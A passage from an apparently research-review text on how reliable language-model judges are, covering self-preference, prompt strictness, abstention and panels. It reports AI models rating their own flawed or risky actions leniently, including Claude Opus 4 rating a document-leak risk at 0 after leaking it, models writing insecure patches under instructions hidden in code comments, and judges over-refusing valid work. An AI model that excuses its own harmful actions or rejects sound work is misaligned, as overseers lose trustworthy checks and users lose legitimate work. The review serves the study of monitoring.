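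GPT-5 was also the best of the 12 models at programming, so its failures may have been subtler than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how often all the judges were right about them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. The fourth group, the programs easiest to judge, contained no cases from GPT-5. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 among the hardest programs, which is indistinguishable from 1.

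This control covers difficulty for judges in general. It doesn't cover a program that is especially hard for GPT-5. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write a program based on the misunderstanding and then, as judge, check the program against the same misunderstanding. Several details fit this explanation:

- GPT-oss-120B was about nine times as likely to pass failures by its relative GPT-5 as failures by unrelated models, but only six times as likely to pass its own. Recognition of its own work can't explain the larger number.
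- Nine open models also guessed which outputs were their own. Their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. That looks like favouritism, but a model may also "recognize" a program because it would have solved the problem in the same way, mistakes included.
- A panel of five judges, one from each family, reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 by majority vote. GPT-5 had only one vote, so at least two other judges must have missed each failure that the panel passed. Part of the original 20 was probably difficulty that the other judges shared.

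The panel reduced the ratio for four of its five members on the programming tests, but made no measurable difference on IFEval. Voting can't remove errors the judges share, and the judges agreed more often than chance predicts even on criteria that every model had failed.

Self-preference also depends on the format of the verdict. The open models showed clearly stronger self-preference when they compared two IFEval responses directly than when they checked one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for subjective judgment.

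On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its treatment of other models would predict. Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite bias, with a ratio of 0.71. Many of the criteria are subjective and no program can check them, so a majority of five other judges served as the standard. One comparison closely resembles the swap by Roytburg and colleagues because it uses only criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed according to that majority. GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass itself as to pass Claude on these criteria (interval 1.32 to 1.62). Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a defect and for topics such as communication and when to refer a patient to emergency care.

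### An action in the judge's own earlier turn

A judge that reviews its own work often does so in the same conversation. An agent writes a patch (a change to a program), and the developer then asks it whether the patch is correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared this with a new conversation in which the user pastes in the same patch, so the patch's quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

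GPT-5 wrote patches for real software bugs, and the project's tests showed which ones worked. When it rated the patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, so a working patch almost always got a higher rating than a failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the model had become worse at telling them apart, not just more lenient overall.

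In another test, the researchers hid instructions in the code's comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

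Putting a patch in the judge's own turn isn't enough to cause the drop in AUROC on the bug fixes. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. But in separate scenarios with phishing emails and fake system warnings, models rated risky actions more leniently when the actions appeared in their own turn, even though they hadn't generated them. The cause may therefore differ between tasks.

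Testing a monitor on a fixed collection of examples can therefore overstate how well it will work in deployment. The examples usually come from other models or people, so a monitor that scores 0.99 on the test may score only 0.89 in deployment, where it judges its own actions. More reasoning didn't help consistently. Moving the action into a new conversation is simple but takes more computation, because the model has to reread the material. The experiments used short tasks, and nobody has shown how large the effect is after hundreds of steps of real work.

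### Why a label did little in one study and more in the other

Khullar and colleagues also told the judges who had written an insecure patch, while keeping the patch in the user's turn. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a scale of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. They conclude that naming the author doesn't by itself produce the bias. Five months later, Chae and colleagues found that a label alone changed the scores of all ten judges.

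The two studies' numbers conflict less than their conclusions. Chae and colleagues found a label effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 for the story sets, about 7% of the range, and an effect of about 2% for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues found a spread of up to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range, which does not rule out an effect of similar size. Chae and colleagues could detect the effect because they collected 4,800 ratings on matched pairs, whereas Khullar and colleagues were looking for the much larger shifts that come from the model's own turn.

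The judged material also differs between the two studies. An insecure patch has a flaw that the judge can find in the code regardless of the label, but no fact settles whether a list of story ingredients is original, so a label can influence that score more. If this is right, labels should matter least when a judge checks facts and most when it rates matters of taste, but neither study compared the two kinds of task within one experiment.

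The studies also don't explain why placing work in a model's own earlier turn influences its judgment so much more than telling it that it wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment, and that the model then stays consistent with it. Whatever the cause, deleting the author's name from the prompt won't remove this influence if the work still appears in the judge's own earlier turn.

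### Comparing a model's output with a person's

A model may also have to choose between its own output and a person's. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on such tasks, and none met that standard.

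Suppose a model acting as judge preferred its own output to a better version by an employee. Self-preference would be only one possible explanation. The model might also favour AI-written work in general, or miss what makes the employee's version better. To test for self-preference, a researcher could have the model compare the employee's version with an equally weak output from another model. If it preferred that output just as often, self-preference would explain little of its original choice.

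### Which forms hold up

The evidence is strongest for leniency towards an action in the model's own earlier turn, because the comparison holds the action fixed and, on the coding task, independent tests show which ratings were wrong. There is also good evidence that some large judges favour their own failed answers over other models' failures, since the preference remains after the swap and, for some judges, even when the comparison is restricted to identical wrong answers. GPT-5's lenient errors on its own failed programs are well established, but their cause is not. Labels have a real but mostly small effect. The broad claim that language models prefer their own work has the weakest support, because about half of the judges in the equal-quality study favoured other models and the blind ratings of story sets showed no common tendency.

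The remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. If a judge responds to its own style or to a label, a developer can rewrite the text or remove the label. Neither step will help if the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the text. The developer then needs a judge that makes different mistakes, or evidence that settles the question, such as a test result.

Missing evidence, like a hard question, can make a judge seem to favor its own model. Suppose the kettle shop finds that its judge passes 45 of 100 failed refunds by an agent running on the same model. If the judge can't see the payment record, it may be passing nearly half of all failed refunds, whichever model the agent runs on. The shop can check by giving the judge 100 failed refunds from another model's agent. If the judge passes 45 of those too, switching to another company's judge won't solve the problem, but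 showing the judge the payment record might.

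## What changes when the judge is prompted differently

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way for a developer to change a judge, since it needs no new evidence and no other model. If the kettle shop's judge passes too many failed refunds, telling it to be stricter will probably make it flag more of them, but it may also flag more successful refunds.

Youden's index doesn't fully separate better judgment from greater suspicion, because it can change when only the threshold moves. Signal detection theory, which describes how observers pick out faint signals, offers a cleaner measure. It assumes that a judge finds some amount of evidence of a fault in each item and flags the item if that amount exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives two formulas:

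d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the detection rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes faulty from correct work. The threshold, c, is lower for a judge that flags more readily. A judge that flags 50% of faulty work and 16% of correct work has a d′ of about 1. If a stricter prompt raises those rates to 69% and 31%, d′ is still about 1, although Youden's index rises from 0.34 to 0.38.

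Rewording the prompt shifts a judge's threshold more easily than its sensitivity. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changed a safety rubric from strict to lenient, four judges reversed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. A more lenient rubric should change some verdicts, but the judges also reversed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear-cut cases. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompts meant to bias models towards one answer reliably shifted the threshold in all 14 comparisons that left room for a shift, but reliably changed sensitivity in only three.

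### Demanding strictness

A legal brief can cite a real case but give a page that doesn't support the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in US court opinions and briefs to create errors. The easiest errors to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the hardest changed only the page number. For the hardest errors, each judge read the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, which was enough to decide.

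The 14 judges flagged at least 93% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. One paragraph quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly made the point.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the judge to check that any quoted words appeared on the page, to accept a citation only if that page supported the specific claim, and not to report an explicit statement it couldn't find. Every judge's detection rate for wrong pages rose, by 6.5 to 35.5 points, but so did its false-alarm rate, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. The table shows five of the judges on court opinions, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

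| Judge | Wrong pages flagged | Correct citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% | 1.33 → 1.45 |
| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 1.41 → 1.12 |

Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the judges "more skeptical overall, not more selective" is too harsh for most of them. On court opinions, detection rose by more than false alarms for 13 of the 14 judges, and sensitivity (d′) rose for 12. But the threshold (c) moved much further, falling by about 0.4 on average while d′ rose by only about 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling right pages from wrong ones. On briefs, detection rose by more than false alarms for 11 judges, but the figures are less precise because few citations in that collection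 gave a page number.

Even a real gain in sensitivity may not be worth having when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 citations gave the wrong page, GPT-5 would catch about seven more of them with the stricter prompt but raise about 50 more false alarms. An ordinary text search could find some of these errors without a judge. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 had missed with the original prompt, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page.

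A developer can also make a judge stricter with a numerical cut-off. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges built on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models needed cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998 to bring their acceptance rate down to 35%. At those cut-offs, the judges rejected mostly answers they had rated as probably correct.

### Asking a model to doubt

Some prompts ask for scepticism without saying what to be sceptical about. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) asked models whether the causal reasoning in 304 short scenarios was valid or flawed. Whatever the model answered, the next message suggested that the answer might be inaccurate and asked the model to rethink.

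| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 13% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 38% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 21% | 100% | 87% |

GPT-5.2 was five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it could distinguish them to some extent. Its accuracy still fell slightly because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose because it started with many wrong answers. This prompt cast doubt on the model's own verdict, not on the work under review, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges told to distrust what they read.

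Chang also describes a procedure that retries a failed answer with a prompt calling the model "highly skeptical" and telling it to ignore the user's hints. Chang warns that making this prompt too strong leads to "paranoid over-refusal", and reports that the judge sometimes rejected short but valid reasoning. These observations are qualitative, since Chang didn't test the sceptical wording separately from the rest of the procedure.

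A judge may also be too sceptical even with a neutral prompt. In another part of the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid causal claims when given such a prompt. For example, it called it an oversimplification to say that striking a match caused it to light, because the match also needed oxygen and no wind. A stricter prompt is unlikely to help a judge like that, just as GPT-4o gained little from longer code-review prompts because it already rejected nearly all faulty programs.

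One possible exception comes from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested judges of images and text after showing them a persuasive explanation for each answer. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with the explanation alone. Their acceptance of right answers was 11% higher than with no explanation. The two comparisons have different baselines, so they don't show that the instruction improved both. The explanations may account for the higher acceptance.

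### Permission to withhold a verdict

A developer can also give the judge an option other than a definite verdict, instead of asking it to be strict. Xu tested whether judges use such an option on 285 real-world claims from the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC. The benchmark labels 150 of them as having conflicting evidence, 35 as having insufficient evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted. Every judge received the evidence that human annotators had collected, so its errors couldn't come from a search that missed one side.

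The prompt strongly encouraged the label "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that label, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all labeled "conflicting". Xu also tried a neutral prompt with only a short description of each of the four labels. The table shows how often judges chose "supports" or "refutes" when the benchmark's label was neither.

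| Judge | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt | Conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Insufficient evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 20% |

One claim was that chain migration lets an immigrant to the United States bring dozens of relatives. According to the evidence, a citizen can't sponsor an aunt or cousin directly, but can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. An earlier panel of three judges, given the same detailed prompt, answered "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.91.

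The detailed prompt roughly halved three judges' one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, but it isn't clear how much of that is better judgment. Xu's results table implies that the prompt also made judges wrongly call 2 to 15 more of every 100 one-sided claims conflicting, although Xu writes in the discussion that these errors became less common. If the table is right, some of the improvement came from a lower threshold for calling evidence conflicting. Mistral Small 4's results fit this explanation, because it had the lowest rate of one-sided verdicts and the highest rate of false "conflicting" labels (18%).

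The judges could often detect the conflict when asked about it directly. In a new conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra reported both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly called supported or refuted, the two judges reported both sides only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance.

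In a second procedure, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with that list available. When the judges still chose a side on a conflicting claim, their lists often contained evidence against that choice: in 18 of 27 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for GPT-oss-120B and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4.

Making the list reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims but wrongly labeled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims as conflicting. Only GPT-oss-120B improved without a measurable drawback, from 48% to 39%.

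All these rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which may be unreliable for conflicting evidence. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one marked three as unresolved conflicts and the other marked two, with none in common. Some of the judges' one-sided verdicts may therefore be defensible.

### A separate controller

Since the judges didn't reliably act on conflicts they could identify, Xu suggests that a separate component should decide whether to issue the verdict. In the version Xu tested, another model breaks the claim into parts and marks the evidence on each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If the evidence on any important part is mixed, a program changes a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". The program then withholds any remaining one-sided verdict if the judges' mean confidence is too low.

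With a confidence threshold of 0.85, the controller lowered the earlier panel's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 8.7%, but the share of supported and refuted claims it judged correctly also fell, from 78% to 64%. A confidence threshold of 0.90 without the controller did almost as well, with 10.7% one-sided verdicts and 65% correct. When Xu matched the two methods exactly on the number of one-sided verdicts, the controller was slightly worse at one level and slightly better at another.

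The model that looked for mixed evidence flagged 13 of the panel's 28 mistaken one-sided verdicts, but also 21 of the 100 claims whose evidence really was one-sided. Xu presents the controller as a probe, not a solution. The check did help rank verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong, so a better controller might use it.

### Missing facts that don't matter

Telling a judge to withhold its verdict whenever something is missing can also be a mistake, because the missing fact may not affect the answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses medical scoring systems to test the distinction between missing facts that affect the answer and those that don't. The CHADS₂ score, for instance, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure,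 diabetes and an age of at least 75. A total of two or more means high risk. A patient with an earlier stroke is therefore at high risk whatever the other answers are. If the record mentions only high blood pressure and leaves out the rest, it isn't possible to tell whether the total reaches two.

The known facts settle a case if the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total stays below it. Watanabe and colleagues built 94 cases from 16 scoring systems and tested each model only on systems it could explain correctly. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". A plain prompt asked for only the answer, while a cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged models to answer "unable to determine" when in doubt. The table shows the share of correct answers on cases with missing facts.

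| Model | Known facts settle the case, plain → cautious | Known facts don't settle it, plain → cautious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 86% | 57% → 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 89% | 32% → 43% |
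| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% → 72% | 62% → 69% |

With a cautious prompt instead of a plain one, all eight models did better on cases that the known facts leave unsettled, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on cases that the facts settle. Watanabe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases needless abstention. Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.45 between accuracy on the two kinds of case across all combinations of model and prompt, but much of that correlation reflects differences between models.

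The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and also encouraged models to abstain. Compared with a prompt that asked only for the reasoning, it lowered accuracy on settled cases for four models and raised it for two. Each accuracy figure is based on about 30 cases or fewer, so small changes mean little.

The errors help explain why encouraging models to abstain wasn't enough. In 102 of the 125 wrong answers given with step-by-step reasoning, the model filled in a plausible value for a missing fact and then treated it as known, which left it no reason to abstain. Having the model calculate the lowest and highest possible totals would address this error directly, but Watanabe and colleagues didn't test that.

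### Rules that overrule the judge

A developer who doesn't trust the judge to withhold a verdict when the evidence is insufficient can have a program override the judge. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied such a system on 293 claims. The judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, gave a verdict and recorded whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. A program then checked the verdict against four rules and replaced it with "not enough information" if it broke any of them. For example, a verdict of "supported" needed at least one passage that the judge had marked as supporting with enough confidence.

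In the main test, 34 claims that the benchmark labelled as supported or refuted ended as "not enough information". The judge received the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of the 33, and the other 18 got that verdict from the rules. A better search couldn't have fixed any of the 33, though someone who saw only the final verdicts might conclude that the system needed one.

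One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found the passage that contradicts this, marked it as refuting and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule detected the inconsistency but could only replace the verdict with another wrong one. Five of the 18 cases were of this kind, and in all five, taking the verdict from the judge's own marks on the passages would have given the right label.

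The most harmful rule required a second check of who had said what if the claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared". The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this check because "states" was misread as a verb. The rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. By contrast, a rule about contradictory passages overturned five verdicts, all of which had been wrong.

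Overall, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and produced five. When ten judges from eight model families read the same fixed evidence, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22, even though this test left out the most harmful rule. The net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of 15 for another. The judge that lost 15 often reported too little coverage of the claim to satisfy one of the rules. A rule that helps one judge can therefore make a different model less accurate.

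These rules worked like a stricter threshold because they could only turn a verdict into an abstention. That may suit a system in which a wrong verdict does much more harm than a missing one. The researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact balance between wrong and missing verdicts may differ on new claims.

### Naming what to check

Most of the prompts so far told the judge how strict or careful to be, but a developer can instead change the question or the steps. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three judges explanations of why a system had denied a request. A good explanation names facts that the requester could change to get approval. When the judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, their ratings hardly separated good explanations from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. When they rated whether changing exactly those facts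 would get the request allowed, the AUROCs were 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67.

However, a rating of overall quality did about as well as the specific question for two judges and better for the third, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.67. The judges gave all the ratings in response to one prompt, so including the specific question may have improved the overall rating.

Labelling the evidence can help too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), judges checked choices between several options against excerpts that didn't name the option they described. In about 60% of their false alarms, the judges explained that they couldn't tell which option an excerpt was about. They stopped giving that reason once each excerpt was labelled. Some judges still treated "not proven" as "wrong", rejecting correct work because nothing in the excerpts confirmed it. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) is meant to prevent this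 error by defining "refuted" as a contradiction that the evidence explicitly states and "insufficient" as silence. *LLMpedia* reports that judges confuse the two without such a rule, but gives no error rates with and without it.

The evidence is stronger for procedures that make the judge work through specific items. Fox and colleagues' judges improved most when they had to give a verdict on each fact, Mohammadi's judge caught more procedural lapses when told to check each step, and all 14 of Andrade and colleagues' judges improved when they first described what success should look like. In each case the judge became better at telling good work from bad, whereas a general demand for strictness mostly shifted its threshold for passing work. Verma's prompt falls in between because it combined a general instruction to take more care with a specific check for quoted words.

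Xu's results show that a list alone may not be enough, because the judge could still ignore it when giving an overall verdict. Fox and colleagues' procedure used a rule to decide the final verdict. This difference may explain why one procedure helped more than the other, but the tasks and models also differed, and nobody has compared the two on the same cases.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) combines several of these ideas in one prompt. It gives the judge one requirement at a time with numbered pieces of evidence, and asks for "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". A program then changes "satisfied" or "violated" to "unknown" if the judge cites no valid evidence. Like the fact-checking rules, this step risks discarding a correct verdict because the judge cited its evidence badly.

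Telling the kettle shop's judge to "be strict about refunds" would mainly move its threshold. If the judge has the payment record, it would be more useful to tell it to find the payment service's response, check that the payment succeeded, and compare the amount with $40.

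## How the choice of model and the use of panels change the errors

If a better prompt doesn't fix the kettle shop's judge, the shop can switch to another model or let several models vote. How much either change helps depends on which mistakes the models make and whether they make the same ones.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models as judges of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the verified correct answer, so it didn't lack evidence. The researchers ran every model with three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 set-ups.

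Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no set-up fell below 92.7%. The researchers also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. The table shows six of the ten judges, each of which gave 3,600 verdicts. The error counts are calculated from the published shares.

| Judge | Accuracy | False passes | False alarms | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97% |
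| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | 44% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same number of errors, but Haiku raised twice as many false alarms. Leniency shows only whether a judge's errors lean toward false passes or false alarms, not how many it makes. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-oss-120B have almost the same leniency, though Terra made about twice as many errors of each kind. Leniency also depends on the answers being judged, since a judge given mostly wrong answers has more chances to make a false pass.

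The direction of a judge's errors can change with the difficulty of the verdict. All 60 set-ups agreed on 429 answers. At least 90% of them agreed on another 124, and the majority verdict served as the correct label. The researchers labelled the remaining 47 by hand. These 47 ambiguous answers were 8% of the total and accounted for 79% of the errors. Accuracy on them ranged from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for GPT-oss-120B.

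On the 124 near-agreement answers, all 57 of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, and all 27 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's were false passes. Terra erred most often on the ambiguous answers, where 64% of its errors were false passes. A developer who tested Terra only on clear cases would wrongly expect it to be too strict on ambiguous ones.

Most of the labels came from the judges' own votes, so a mistake shared by all 60 set-ups would count as a correct verdict, and the true accuracy may be lower than 96.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded answers from a related model, which could explain some of its leniency.

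Between the shortest prompt and the longest, the ten judges' combined false passes fell from about 330 to about 249, while their false alarms rose from about 76 to about 226. Under the longest prompt, judges had to reject an answer that matched the key if its reasoning contained a critical error, so some of the extra false alarms may come from a stricter definition of "correct". Changing the reasoning effort made no measurable difference, perhaps because comparing an answer with a key takes little reasoning.

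### Half-met requirements and invented ones

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer work. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases. In each, a judge reads a research report or a coding agent's trajectory and decides whether it meets one criterion. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the trajectories about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers resolved the rest.

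Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of trajectories, with 89.4%. These models did about as well as the human annotators, who scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on trajectories against the final labels.

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two main types. In the first, the judge treats partial evidence as proof that the work meets the whole criterion. In one condensed example, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asked for a key, and the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion prohibited quoting or paraphrasing the instructions. The judge passed the reply because the assistant had kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

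In the second type, the judge requires something the criterion doesn't ask for, such as particular wording or an explanation. Jin and Chen's code reviewers often did the same when they rejected correct programs.

The leading models tended to make different mistakes, and the pattern changed with the task. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict. These patterns come from reading examples, so they don't show how large the differences are.

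A prompt that improves one model's judgments can make another's worse. Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, and tested this instruction on a fifth of the benchmark. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding trajectories by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking for verdicts on four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's coding score, often by more than ten points.

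Sometimes two judges disagree because the criterion has two reasonable readings. Suppose the kettle shop tells its judge to fail any reply that makes a false claim about refunds. A customer asks about a refund, and the agent replies with delivery times. One judge may pass the reply because it makes no claim about refunds, while another may fail it because it doesn't answer the customer's question. A third model can't settle this, because the shop hasn't decided which reading it intends. Until it does, its reported failure rate will depend on which reading its judge applies.

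### What a stronger judge improves

More capable judges make fewer mistakes of many kinds. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax models. Some older weaknesses have nearly disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no preference for longer answers, at least with the one prompt it used for pairwise comparison.

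*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the trajectories of medical agents. Within the Qwen3 and GPT-oss families, larger judges did better. MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, did worse than Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, especially on wrong doses. The best judges had a paired discrimination of 0.81, but if 1% of real trajectories were faulty, three out of four of the strongest judge's warnings would be false alarms.

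Larger judges are not reliably better across model families. On RuVerBench's coding trajectories, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 71.6%, and one with 122 billion scored only 75.0%. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9B judge beat its 27B relative and two judges of similar size from other families. All four were about equally accurate on the claims they decided (72% to 81%), so the larger models lost mostly because they declined to decide more often. One of them, a Nemotron model, decided only 79 of the 300 claims.

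A stronger judge may also have to grade work from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers detected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If a developer upgrades the agent and keeps the old judge, the pass rate may rise partly because the judge misses more wrong answers.

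None of this replaces the source material, as Kumar and colleagues' most expensive judge showed when it had to work without the document.

### General and specialised judges in training

Judges that supply rewards for training tend to accept too much or reject too much, depending on how their developers built them. Gupta and Joshi found that general language models mostly accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept answers with almost no content.

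Specialised verifiers are more accurate overall but tend to reject correct answers written in unusual forms. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its Youden's index is therefore 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the general judge. The comparison is rough because researchers made the wrong answers in the AceMath test by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

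Two verifiers with the same index can have different effects on training. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers added random errors to the rewards until the index was 0.3. The trained model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false passes. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more damage than random ones. A false pass that the model can reproduce teaches it to do bad work, whereas a false alarm withholds a reward for good work.

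Training with a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a much better model. xVerify, a specialised verifier far more accurate than a rule-based checker, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Fourteen judges of feedback for students

Jain and colleagues tested single judges and panels on feedback for high-school students. Fourteen models each read 366 faulty Python programs and wrote comments to help the students fix them. The same models then judged all the comments. People labelled the comments from six of the models, which took about 200 hours.

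The judges mentioned earlier typically accepted more than 96% of valid comments but flagged less than 25% of invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so accepting every comment would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. With this mix of comments, its accuracy works out to about 82%, which is lower than if it had accepted everything.

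The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, and several are much older, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges. But the effect of class balance doesn't depend on the model's age.

Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments was valid. A single judge's estimate could be off by up to 17.6 points. They then tried three ways of combining the judges.

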